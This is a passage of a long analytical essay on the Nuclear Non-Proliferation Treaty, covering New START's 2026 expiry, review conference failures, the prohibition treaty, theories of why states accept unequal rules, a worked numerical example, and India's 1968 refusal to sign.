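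New START had weakened well before it expired. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Associated Press (2026) notes that he still promised to respect the treaty's limits. In September 2025 he offered to observe them for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied.

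New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for a better and more modern treaty. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that American officials objected mainly that the old treaty left out Russia's short-range weapons, of which Kristensen and colleagues count about 1,800, and did not cover China. China's disarmament ambassador replied that China would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage, because the United States and Russia had to make cuts first.

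The expiry did not lead to an immediate build-up. Six days later, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Russia can withdraw that political statement at any time, and no inspector can check whether it is complying. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) estimates that the two countries could deploy hundreds more warheads within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. They could begin by loading stored warheads, so deployments could rise sharply while the world total hardly changed.

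Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. At the start of December, none of the three countries was negotiating with either of the others to limit or reduce arsenals, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Article VI requires states to pursue negotiations, so the lack of talks is harder to defend than the size of the arsenals.

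### The 1995 bargain

The non-nuclear states had their best opportunity to demand more disarmament in 1995, when Article X(2) required the parties to decide how long the treaty would last. The nuclear-weapon states and most Western governments wanted to extend it indefinitely. Indonesia and a group of other non-aligned states proposed successive 25-year periods, which would have brought the next decision in 2020.

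Canada collected signatures in support of indefinite extension from more than a hundred of the 178 parties, so a majority was certain. But a vote would have exposed a split over the treaty's future, so the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, assembled a package that the parties adopted without a vote on 11 May.

The package had three parts besides the extension. A statement of principles and objectives called for a treaty by 1996 banning all nuclear tests, and for early agreement on a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons (plutonium and highly enriched uranium). It also called for "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear-weapon states to cut their arsenals, with elimination as the ultimate goal. A second decision strengthened the review process, so that preparatory meetings would deal with substance as well as procedure. A resolution sponsored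 by the United States, Russia and Britain called for a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Arab governments had insisted on this because Israel had nuclear weapons and was outside the treaty.

Critics say that the non-nuclear states gave up their main leverage in return for promises. The nuclear-weapon states needed a majority to extend the treaty in 1995, and with renewable terms they would have needed one again every 25 years. Instead, the extension was permanent and legally binding. The extension decision mentions the principles and the new review process but does not make the extension conditional on either, so the parties cannot cancel it if the promises are not kept.

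The leverage got results while it lasted. The test ban was the only promise in the 1995 principles with a firm deadline, and governments completed that treaty in September 1996. No later disarmament commitment under the NPT has had comparable success, although the years just after the Cold War were also unusually favourable to arms control.

The non-nuclear states could never have fully used their leverage over the NPT's extension without hurting themselves. Letting the treaty lapse would have freed their neighbours to build nuclear weapons, the same danger that had led them to accept a weak Article VI in 1968. Most governments had also already declared their support for indefinite extension, so the holdouts could have embarrassed the nuclear-weapon states by forcing a vote but could not have won it. Critics are right that renewable terms would have given the non-nuclear states regular occasions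 to bargain, but it is much less clear that they could have obtained disarmament that way.

### What became of the commitments of 2000 and 2010

The stronger review process was meant to replace some of that lost leverage. It seemed to be working in 2000, when the parties agreed on thirteen practical steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals. In 2010 the parties agreed on a 64-item action plan, with 22 items on disarmament. It repeated many of the earlier steps, partly because governments had not carried them out.

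| Commitment | Where agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the test-ban treaty into force | 2000, 2010 | Not met. Nine states whose ratification it needs have not ratified, among them China, Russia and the United States |
| Refrain from nuclear test explosions | 2000, 2010 | Largely kept. No nuclear-weapon state has openly tested since 1996, though the United States accuses China of a test in 2020 |
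| Negotiate a treaty ending production of fissile material for weapons | 2000 (within five years), 2010 | Not met. Talks in Geneva never got past preliminaries |
| Bring START II into force, conclude START III and preserve the treaty limiting missile defences | 2000 | Not met. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, Russia then abandoned START II, and the two sides never concluded START III |
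| Bring New START into force and implement it | 2010 | Met. In force from 2011, with both sides within its limits by 2018; expired in 2026 without a successor |
| Make further cuts in arsenals | 2000, 2010 | Partly met. The United States, Russia, Britain and France made cuts; China did not |
| Be more open about arsenals and report regularly | 2000, 2010 | Partly met, then reversed. The five filed reports in 2014, but Britain and France have since stopped publishing stockpile figures |
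| Reduce the role of nuclear weapons in security policy | 2000, 2010 | Not met. SIPRI finds that states are relying on them more |
| Hold a conference in 2012 on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction | 2010 | Not met. The UN has held yearly meetings since 2019, without Israel or the United States |

The nuclear-weapon states were best at fulfilling commitments that matched what they already wanted, and worst where domestic politics or a rival stood in the way. Obama and Medvedev had signed New START a month before the 2010 conference opened, so the promise to implement it added nothing to what they had already agreed to do. The US Senate had rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, months before the American delegation agreed to the first of the thirteen steps. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

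Several failures occurred when relations among the great powers were fairly good. George W. Bush's government left the missile defence treaty because it wanted to build defences against states such as North Korea, and at the 2005 conference it no longer treated the thirteen steps as binding policy. Non-nuclear states that had counted on the 2000 agreement learned that it might not survive a change of US president.

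### How the review conferences ended

| Conference | Result |
|---|---|
| 1975 | Agreed declaration |
| 1980 | No agreement, mainly because of disputes over a test ban and superpower disarmament |
| 1985 | Agreed declaration, which recorded the disagreement over a test ban |
| 1990 | No agreement, mainly because of the test ban |
| 1995 | Indefinite extension and the accompanying package, but no agreed review of the treaty's operation |
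| 2000 | Agreed document with the thirteen steps |
| 2005 | No agreement, after disputes over the 2000 commitments, Iran and the Middle East |
| 2010 | Agreed action plan |
| 2015 | No agreement. The United States, with Britain and Canada, rejected the terms for a conference on a Middle East zone |
| 2022 | No agreement. Russia objected to references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which it occupies in Ukraine |
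| 2026 | No agreement. The United States and Iran could not settle a paragraph on Iran |

Review conferences had failed before, but never three times in a row. The immediate cause in 1980 and 1990 was disagreement over disarmament itself, whereas the last three conferences broke down over regional conflicts. The recent failures are therefore poor evidence that anger over disarmament alone is now paralysing the treaty.

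Even so, there was disappointment over disarmament at all three conferences. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an eyewitness account of the 2026 conference's last day, Elbahtimy (2026) says the clashes of 2015 and 2022 hid wide dissatisfaction with drafts that many delegates thought weak. The clashes and the dissatisfaction are easier to separate in 2026 because observers followed the text through successive drafts.

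The immediate obstacle in 2026 was paragraph 15 of the final draft, which expressed serious concern about unresolved breaches of safeguards agreements and added that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing anonymous diplomats, that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and also objected that the draft had dropped an earlier version's condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

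The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, could have put the text forward and made one side block it publicly. He chose not to, so no state formally blocked it. He later called the paragraph "a very important reason" for the impasse but said other sections had caused difficulties too. The American delegate told the closing session that his government would have accepted the final draft, and blamed Iran.

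By then the five nuclear-weapon states had already had much of the disarmament section removed. They disagreed sharply about one another's arsenals. The United States accused China of a rapid build-up, and China accused the United States of trying to shift its responsibilities onto others. But Flatoff and Kimball describe the five working together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. United Nations staff compared the first draft with the last and found that the disarmament section had changed most. Passages that disappeared or became weaker included:

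- the urgency of disarmament
- criticism of states for expanding or modernising their arsenals
- a successor to New START
- a halt to producing fissile material
- promises not to be the first to use nuclear weapons
- binding guarantees for non-nuclear states

The final draft called on the five nuclear-weapon states only to engage in "constructive dialogue", which it said "could facilitate future arms control discussions". This was less than Article VI already requires. Kimball (2026) says in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the five forced out any wording that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently.

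They also weakened a proposal for more accountability. Under earlier drafts, each nuclear-weapon state would present a national report for interactive discussion in every review cycle. Elbahtimy found that the last draft limited this to the next cycle and moved it to a "private plenary", which probably excluded outside organisations. The non-nuclear states did manage to keep language supporting the test-ban treaty and opposing new tests, despite strong American resistance.

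The disarmament dispute probably did not cause the failure. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa said afterwards that many non-nuclear states had shown considerable flexibility, which suggests they would have accepted even a weak text. But Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) argues that disputes over North Korea or the Zaporizhzhia plant might have stopped the document if Iran had not. Elbahtimy adds that the treaty's traditional supporters had become indifferent to the draft. If he is right, the concessions that kept the support of the five nuclear-weapon states also left other governments with little reason to fight for the draft.

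### The prohibition treaty

Some non-nuclear states had stopped relying on the review conferences years earlier. From 2013 they met at separate conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people and the environment, including the one in Nayarit where the Marshall Islands made its accusation. They then decided to write a ban without waiting for the nuclear-armed states. In July 2017, 122 states voted at the UN to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies stayed away from the talks.

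The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force on 22 January 2021. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, its members may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or allow another state to station them on their territory. They must also help people harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons.

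These rules apply equally to every member. A nuclear-armed state can join after destroying its weapons, or join first and agree to a verified plan with a deadline for destroying them. No member can keep a nuclear arsenal, a privilege the NPT leaves to the five.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) notes, so its prohibition binds none of them. Most members already belonged to regional nuclear-weapon-free zones and gave up little by joining. Membership growth has also slowed. The treaty had 73 parties in February 2025 and 75 when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, by which time another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026).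 Fewer than half of the NPT's non-nuclear members have joined.

That review conference met in New York, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa presiding, to work on a plan of action for the next five years. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that delegates discussed how to verify disarmament, help victims and attract more members. Japan did not attend, which angered Setsuko Thurlow, a Hiroshima survivor who spoke at the campaigners' forum the day before. ICAN's live coverage showed delegates still in session on 4 December, the last scheduled day.

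The nuclear-weapon states object that the prohibition treaty does not address the security reasons for which states keep nuclear weapons, and that it could compete with the NPT. The second concern looks overstated so far, because no state has left the NPT for the new treaty, and the new treaty's preamble calls the NPT a cornerstone of disarmament and non-proliferation. The new treaty also requires members to keep at least the safeguards they already had. Its members rejected the NPT's inequality but kept their own promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

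### The nuclear-weapon states' defence

The nuclear-weapon states say they have made deep cuts. The United States and Russia have, and their reductions since 1986 are too large to dismiss as symbolic. Britain and France also hold fewer warheads than they did at the end of the Cold War. China cannot claim cuts, because its arsenal, though always much smaller, is now the largest it has ever been.

The timing of the cuts weakens the defence. Kristensen and colleagues write that officials often credit current or recent arms control agreements, but that the overwhelming portion of the reduction came in the 1990s. Some of it began in 1991, when George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev made parallel announcements and withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. The United States also roughly halved its usable stockpile between 2001 and 2009. But these cuts are not evidence of progress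 now, because the number of usable warheads has been increasing for nine years. They also don't show an intention to disarm completely. The five nuclear-weapon states still hold 95% of the world's usable warheads and, according to Kristensen and colleagues, plan to keep large arsenals indefinitely.

They also argue that disarmament depends on security. In January 2022 the five jointly said they wanted to create "a security environment more conducive to progress on disarmament". Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The record partly supports this argument, since the largest cuts followed the end of the Cold War and arms control has collapsed as relations have worsened.

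But good relations have been neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Washington and Moscow agreed on their first limits in 1972, during the Vietnam War. In 1985, with their arsenals close to their peak, they set their differences aside and helped the review conference reach agreement. They then let most of the thirteen steps lapse in the early 2000s, when relations between them were much better than they are now.

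The five are also largely responsible for the conditions they cite. The United States wants China in any new treaty because the Chinese force is growing quickly. China refuses because it has about a sixth as many usable warheads as the United States. Both claims are accurate, so each government can defend its refusal to move first. Non-nuclear states cannot resolve this dispute, but under this argument they must wait for the five to do so.

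## Theories of why states accept or resist unequal rules

Most non-nuclear states have kept their side of the NPT for more than fifty years while waiting for disarmament that has not come. Political scientists used to explain this by describing the treaty either as a cartel, in which the states that already had the bomb forced the rest to go without, or as a grand bargain, in which the rest gave up the bomb willingly in return for what the treaty promised them. The cartel view does not easily explain why Ireland and Mexico, which nobody had to threaten, were so keen on the treaty. If the treaty is a bargain, it is hard to explain why states stay when the nuclear powers have yet to do much of what they promised.

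### Collusion between the superpowers

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman combined the two views in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They built a game-theoretic model in which each government chooses its best course given what it expects the others to do. Most states in the model would rather go without nuclear weapons in a world where few states have them than own them in a world where many do. Coe and Vaynman call the few states that want the weapons anyway "spoilers".

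If nothing stopped the spoilers from getting nuclear weapons, their neighbours could no longer count on a mostly non-nuclear world, and some of them would get weapons too. The superpowers therefore coerce the spoilers, which makes it safe for other states to comply willingly. Coercion takes so many resources that the superpowers can use it against only a few states, so they need most states to comply without it.

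In this model, the regime could break down if the superpowers became unwilling to keep upholding it, or if so many states turned against it that upholding it became too difficult. Resentment of unequal rules matters only if it turns willing states into spoilers. A government can complain about the NPT for decades without weakening it, as long as it still prefers the treaty to a world with many nuclear powers.

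The willing majority gives up the option of building nuclear weapons, which it valued less than being safe from its neighbours' bombs. The superpowers take on enforcement in return for more manageable allies and fewer nuclear-armed opponents. The spoilers lose, which is one reason Coe and Vaynman write of "collusion". The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, a reviewer in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), quotes their other reason, which is that the superpowers reached their understanding in private and sometimes disguised it.

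The United States and the Soviet Union needed each other's cooperation to enforce the treaty. An American threat to cut off a client would have meant little if the client could turn to Moscow for reactors and protection. If Washington had restrained its own clients while Moscow armed its clients, Washington would have borne the burden of enforcement and weakened its position relative to Moscow. Coe and Vaynman find that both superpowers pressured states that resisted the treaty, responded to suspicious nuclear activity, and refrained from helping or reassuring states that wanted the bomb.

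According to Coe and Vaynman, the superpowers could have pushed for a nonproliferation treaty in the 1950s, but each saw advantages in letting selected clients have the bomb. Then France became a difficult ally for Washington, and China quarrelled with Moscow. Coe and Vaynman think that both superpowers learned from this how much trouble a nuclear-armed ally could cause, and became willing to take on the burden of enforcement.

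Leopoldo Nuti, another historian in the Maddux and Macdonald forum, doubts this and thinks the cause was strategic parity. In his view, once Soviet missiles could reach the United States, both sides needed to stabilise Europe, and above all to keep the bomb from West Germany. A Soviet diplomat at the UN said privately that the treaty "is directed against the FRG" (West Germany), and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension.

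The disagreement affects how durable we should expect enforcement to be. If the superpowers had a general interest in keeping their allies non-nuclear, they should have enforced the rules fairly steadily. If they were mainly settling the Cold War in Europe, they should have relaxed enforcement whenever something else mattered more. In several cases they did relax it. Moscow did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington wanted Pakistan's help, and Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, said that it still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Coe and Vaynman find support for their predictions in data on how the superpowers reacted to many such states, so these cases do not refute their model, but they do suggest that non-proliferation was one aim among several.

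Julia Macdonald, who reviewed the article for the same forum, points out that the model has only two superpowers and asks whether China would collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that cooperation is faltering and that Russia and China now obstruct sanctions they once supported. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, losing this cooperation is worse than a rise in American costs, because a state under American pressure can again turn to another major power.

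### When a neighbour's restraint is the reward

Other theories put less weight on the superpowers and more on local rivalries. Daniel Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, starts with two hostile neighbours, each deciding whether to build the bomb. If neither builds it, both score 0. If only one builds it, that state gains influence worth z over its rival at a cost of c, so it scores z − c and the rival scores −z. If both build it, neither gains influence and each scores −c.

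When z is larger than c, the two neighbours face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by arming, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had armed. A treaty that reliably binds both neighbours would benefit both, even if the superpowers do not disarm.

States may still be tempted to arm even when they would all benefit from restraint. Verdier adds a cartel of nuclear powers, which offers each state a payment (*a*) for joining and complying, and threatens a sanction (*d*) if it refuses. The state joins if the payment and the threatened sanction together at least equal what it would gain by arming (*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*). This condition is the same whether or not the neighbour has joined, because in a prisoner's dilemma a neighbour's restraint makes a state safer without reducing its temptation to arm.

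The treaty must also deter members from cheating. In Verdier's model, a member that arms in secret keeps its reward unless inspectors catch it, so the cartel has to offer larger rewards or threaten harsher punishment when inspection is weak.

Verdier uses the model to explain why the superpowers combined one treaty for everybody with many private deals. A uniform offer is easy to negotiate, but it would have to be generous enough for the most reluctant state, and so would give all the others more than they needed to join. The superpowers did better with a modest general offer, plus security guarantees for states that needed more. They left out the states that would have required too many concessions, and punished some of them. Verdier thinks Mexico, Peru and Senegal would have accepted much less than the treaty offered. Norway ruled out nuclear weapons once it had NATO's protection. His model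 accounts for all three groups without the disarmament promise in Article VI.

Some governments wanted nuclear weapons only if a neighbour got them, so they did not face a prisoner's dilemma. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but had no wish to, and that its choice would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. He hoped an agreement among the great powers would spare his government the decision.

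The more states resemble Sweden, the less coercion the regime needs, because such states need little beyond reliable assurance that their neighbours will not build nuclear weapons. If most states instead resemble Verdier's rivals, the nuclear powers must keep rewarding and threatening them indefinitely. The willing majority that Coe and Vaynman describe is closer to Sweden.

Kaplow (2014) argues that if states forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for others doing the same, each will watch whether the others comply. A regime with a record of violations should therefore see more of them, and Kaplow finds support for this in data on past violations. This prediction differs from the claim that broken disarmament promises drive states away, because a non-nuclear state that cares about its neighbours has more to fear from a secret weapons programme next door than from a new American submarine.

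### Can unequal rules be fair?

A state may have good reasons to accept unequal rules that are nonetheless unjust. Joseph Nye (2005), a political scientist and former assistant US secretary of defense, conditionally defended the treaty's inequality. He argued mainly that if more states acquire nuclear weapons, the danger rises for everyone, including people in states without them, so there is a strong moral case for stopping the spread. In his view, Iran and North Korea cannot defeat that case merely by appealing to their sovereign rights.

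But Nye also wrote of "the moral conditions that underlie the NPT bargain". In his view, the nuclear-weapon states should keep reducing the role of their weapons and avoid new programmes that suggest they might use them. They need not disarm promptly unless that would make the world more stable, and in 2005 he thought it would not.

Someone who accepts Nye's standard can still conclude that the nuclear-weapon states are failing to meet it, since SIPRI finds that governments now rely more on nuclear weapons. Under that standard, these states also judge for themselves when disarmament would increase stability.

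In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Nina Tannenwald defines justice as an equitable distribution of benefits and burdens, and fairness as treating like cases alike. She argues that international rules may be unequal if the inequality has a principled basis. In the NPT, that basis is an exchange in which non-nuclear states forgo nuclear weapons and the nuclear powers agree to disarm. This exchange can justify only a temporary inequality, whose end "may be distant, but it cannot be nonexistent". She believes the treaty was meant to transform the world but has become a way of managing it in the interests of the nuclear powers.

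She separates procedural justice, such as who must admit inspectors, from distributive justice, which concerns who gets security and technology. She finds more than two tiers of security. Some states have nuclear weapons, some are protected by an ally's, and the rest must rely on law and morality.

The distribution of civil technology has also become more contentious, because the United States and others have tried to discourage new enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce material for weapons. The United Arab Emirates permanently gave up both activities in a nuclear trade agreement with the United States, which supporters of non-proliferation called a "gold standard". South Korean leaders thought it deeply unfair that Washington allowed Japan to do both while asking South Korea to do neither. Tannenwald writes that non-nuclear states see such restrictions as an attempt by the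 haves to deny others the technology they already have.

Conservative critics such as Christopher Ford think complaints about the treaty's unfairness have little effect on proliferation. They argue that governments decide whether to build a bomb based on their security, so India, Iran and North Korea would have wanted nuclear weapons however well the nuclear powers behaved. Some critics call the talk of fairness a cynical excuse. Tannenwald answers that states with no interest in the bomb make the same complaints. That is a good answer to the charge of cynicism, but it does not show that unfairness changes what states do.

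Tannenwald's better evidence is that non-nuclear states have resisted new duties, including stronger inspections, stricter rules on withdrawal and plans for multinational control of nuclear fuel. A Brazilian delegate told a preparatory meeting that the parties should avoid anything that would "further increase the imbalance" between the two classes. Brazil may also want to protect its enrichment industry from close inspection, and Tannenwald accepts that economic interests or security threats may explain part of the resistance. She still thinks there is strong evidence that states object to these measures because they see them as unfair, not because they see them as ineffective. She and the critics could both be right, because the critics are discussing which states build a bomb, while her evidence is about which states accept stricter rules.

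The political theorist Shampa Biswas objects to how this debate is framed. In *Nuclear Desire* (2014), she argues that the non-proliferation regime helps sustain a global hierarchy with colonial roots. By treating the spread of weapons to new states as the main danger, the regime makes existing arsenals seem normal and draws attention away from people already harmed by nuclear production, such as uranium miners. It also reinforces the idea that the bomb is a mark of power, which encourages states to want the weapons it is supposed to restrain them from seeking. Biswas does not conclude that more states should have the bomb.

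Some politicians see the bomb as Biswas describes. Tannenwald quotes the Japanese nationalist Shintaro Ishihara, who said that the diplomatic voice of countries without nuclear weapons was "overwhelmingly weak". But Biswas's argument is less useful to a government deciding now what to do about a neighbour's weapons programme. Abolition would end the hierarchy, but until it happens, a state like Sweden in 1963 would still want somebody to stop its neighbour from getting the bomb.

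France objected to the hierarchy even though it had nuclear weapons. Dombey, in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, quotes a note from the French embassy in Washington, written while Charles de Gaulle was president. In it, France said that it opposed proliferation but that the draft treaty "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" over the others. France would have been one of the favoured countries, but by staying out it could criticise the privilege and still keep its weapons.

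### Why an enforcer wants its own exemption

The nuclear-weapon states can argue that their exemption also benefits other states. Carnegie Endowment (2010) explains that nobody could force the nuclear-weapon states to disarm or the others to give up their right to build weapons, so the rules had to serve the core interests of the states without weapons. Each superpower also protected many non-nuclear states, which could do without the bomb if they were sure of that protection. If the United States had disarmed in 1970, West Germany might have wanted a bomb. Peter Gowan, in *Twilight of the NPT*, is far more hostile to the treaty, which he thinks its makers designed to lock in the special rights of the five nuclear-weapon states. But he also thinks it survived because most states that could have built a bomb already had a superpower's protection.

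The same exemption also brings the enforcer private benefits. Its weapons give it more influence when fewer states have them. Allies that depend on its protection are also less able to defy it, and Coe and Vaynman think this benefit persuaded the superpowers to enforce the rules. An enforcer might therefore oppose proliferation even where it posed little danger to anyone else. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an enforcer wants these benefits or wants to reduce the danger to others, because both motives lead it to offer protection, punish spoilers and keep its own arsenal.

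Enforcers' self-interest can help sustain the regime. Coercion is expensive and damages goodwill, so a state that gained nothing from the rules would be unlikely to keep enforcing them. An enforcer that gave up its exemption would lose some of its reason to enforce the rules, so making them fairer could weaken their enforcement.

But an enforcer with its own interests will also choose which violations to punish. In 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to civil nuclear trade with India, which had tested nuclear weapons outside the NPT. He wanted closer strategic ties and business for American companies. The group of countries that controls nuclear exports then made an exception to its guidelines for India. Tannenwald thinks the deal signalled that some proliferation was acceptable. Pakistan asked for the same treatment, did not get it, and then blocked talks on a treaty to end the production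 of material for nuclear weapons.

An enforcer may even hide violations. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that publicity can harm a regime in two ways. It shows other states that violations are more common than they thought, and it makes the violator look more threatening. An enforcer that understands this will publicise some violations and keep quiet about others. The United States had a similar concern when it failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing nuclear weapons, and it asked each of them not to test a weapon or reveal its capability. Such silence may prevent other states from arming in response, but it also suits an enforcer that wants to protect a friendly state, and states that don't know about the violation cannot check which reason applies.

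The enforcer's interests can change too. *Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil 2026), a report for the think tank CSIS, describes growing discussion in the United States of letting allies acquire their own nuclear weapons. Elbridge Colby mentioned the idea in his writings before he became under secretary of defense, though he has since said that the United States would "strenuously oppose" proliferation. Of the 42 experts interviewed for the report, 40 said that people in their circles often discuss the idea, which does not mean that those people support it. Even if Washington never changes its policy, the arrangement loses part of its value to allies if they come to doubt American protection.

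### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how these considerations might combine in one government's decision. All the numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

A state inside the regime gets R + B + qD − U. R is the security it would lose by leaving, including its neighbours' restraint and any ally's protection. B is the value of civil benefits. D is what disarmament by the nuclear powers would be worth to it, and q is the chance that they disarm. U is what it loses by having a lower status. A state outside gets V − K − P, where V is the value of the forbidden capability, K is the cost of building it, and P is the penalties the state expects. Suppose B = 2, D = 4, U = 1, V = 9, K = 4 and P = 3, except where the table gives another value.

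| Situation | Value of staying | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Large security benefit, even chance of disarmament (R = 6, q = 0.5) | 6 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 9 | 9 − 4 − 3 = 2 |
| Large security benefit, no chance of disarmament (R = 6, q = 0) | 6 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 7 | 2 |
| Small security benefit, even chance of disarmament (R = 1, q = 0.5) | 1 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 4 | 2 |
| Small security benefit, no chance of disarmament (R = 1, q = 0) | 1 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 2 | 2 |
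| Technology of broad economic value (R = 6, q = 0, V = 20, K = 6) | 6 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 7 | 20 − 6 − 3 = 11 |
| The same technology with larger benefits for members (B = 6) | 6 + 6 + 0 − 1 = 11 | 11 |

A state with a large security benefit stays in the treaty even after it gives up hope of disarmament. It may be angry, and the status cost U may rise, but U would have to rise from 1 to 6 before leaving became as attractive as staying. For a state with a small security benefit, losing hope of disarmament is enough to make the two options equally attractive. Broken promises therefore matter most for states whose security benefit is small because their protectors have become unreliable or their neighbours have already armed.

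With these numbers, the state loses 5 when R falls from 6 to 1 and 2 when it loses hope of disarmament. Neither loss alone makes it want to leave, but together they make it indifferent between staying and leaving. A government that quits after an ally abandons it might blame the broken disarmament promise, and would be partly right.

The last two rows concern a technology that is useful for much more than security, as advanced AI may be. Leaving is now worth 11 to the state, and staying is worth 7. To restore a tie, the regime's founders could raise B from 2 to 6 by sharing more of the benefits, or raise P from 3 to 7 by threatening harsher penalties. Even certain disarmament (q = 1) would only produce a tie. In Coe and Vaynman's model, penalties are practical only while few states need them to comply. With a technology this valuable, many states that had complied willingly would be tempted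 to leave, and the founders would have to punish all of them or give all of them more benefits.

The example treats each state as a single decision-maker, which leaves out differences within the state. A politician may win votes by defying an unfair treaty even when the country would lose by leaving. Scientists and generals may want a nuclear programme for their own reasons, and a parliament can refuse to ratify what a government has signed. People who feel humiliated by a lower status may give U far more weight than their diplomats do.

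In the example, only disarmament is uncertain. A real government also does not know how quickly its own programme will progress, whether others will discover it, or what they will do if they do. Bas and Coe model a state that cannot see its rival's programme clearly and waits until a bomb seems imminent before attacking. Depending on chance, the rival may get a bomb before the state expects it, or the state may start a preventive war by mistake. The penalty P could therefore be nothing or a war.

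A state can also stay in the treaty and cheat, which is why Verdier includes the chance of detection, or stay and refuse every new obligation, as Tannenwald describes. R depends on what other states decide, so if one state leaves, R can fall for its neighbours, who may then leave and lower it for others.

The example also takes the terms of the regime as given, although states bargain over them first. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, shows that states that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more to lose by cheating, which makes an agreement easier to enforce. But they will also live with its terms for longer, so they have more reason to hold out for a better deal. Italy and West Germany's opposition in 1967 to a treaty of unlimited duration fits this reasoning, since they would have had less reason to argue about a division between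 the two classes that they expected to last only ten years.

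## Case histories of states that refused, renounced or left

A government's public explanation is weak evidence of why it resisted the NPT. Complaining that a treaty is unfair is easy and attracts sympathy, whereas few governments would announce that they wanted a bomb for prestige. Private papers are better evidence where they survive. The timing of a state's policy changes is also useful evidence, because the treaty's terms have not changed since 1968, apart from its duration. If a state reversed its policy while the terms stayed the same, the terms alone cannot explain the reversal.

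### India's refusal in 1968

In April 1968, Azim Husain, India's delegate in Geneva, sent Prime Minister Indira Gandhi a top-secret note setting out the public case against the treaty and his private opinion of that case. *NPT and Security Assurances* (Husain, 1968) lists four public reasons for calling the treaty discriminatory: it let the nuclear powers keep building weapons, had no purposeful link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful nuclear work, and imposed inspection only on states without the bomb.

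Privately, he called the first objection "purely tactical" and unconvincing. The treaty was about the spread of weapons, and even Romania and Brazil, its most ardent opponents, had not proposed an amendment to stop the nuclear powers from making more. He also thought India's distinction between peaceful and military explosions was "scientifically untenable". He took the link with disarmament more seriously, and thought India was fully justified in pressing the nuclear powers for early steps.

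Husain advised mentioning the Chinese threat without overplaying it. If China looked like the main reason for refusing to sign, the nuclear powers might offer India more protection and so remove that reason. Alarm about China would also help Indians who wanted a bomb. He also suggested not drawing attention to France, because it was outside the treaty and might one day help India's nuclear programme.

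Nine days later Gandhi's secretary, P. N. Haksar, drafted the delegation's orders, *Instructions to India’s Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar, 1968). India was to judge the treaty by its own interests. Haksar thought it "safe to predict" that any stronger disarmament language other states proposed would not go far enough. India was to vote for it anyway and then explain that it fell short. The delegates were not to mention Pakistan. On 12 June the General Assembly approved the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with India among 21 abstentions.

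Kumar (2020), in *NPT@50*, concludes from these papers that India used idealist language to cover its pursuit of national interests. The papers do show that a better disarmament clause would not have won India's signature. But Haksar also criticised the treaty's inequality in secret, where he had no foreign audience to impress. He wrote that the treaty added another division to a divided world, and compared it to the peace treaty with Japan, which India had refused to sign because it was unequal. He claimed that India had the same right to nuclear weapons as any other country, but thought them neither necessary nor desirable.

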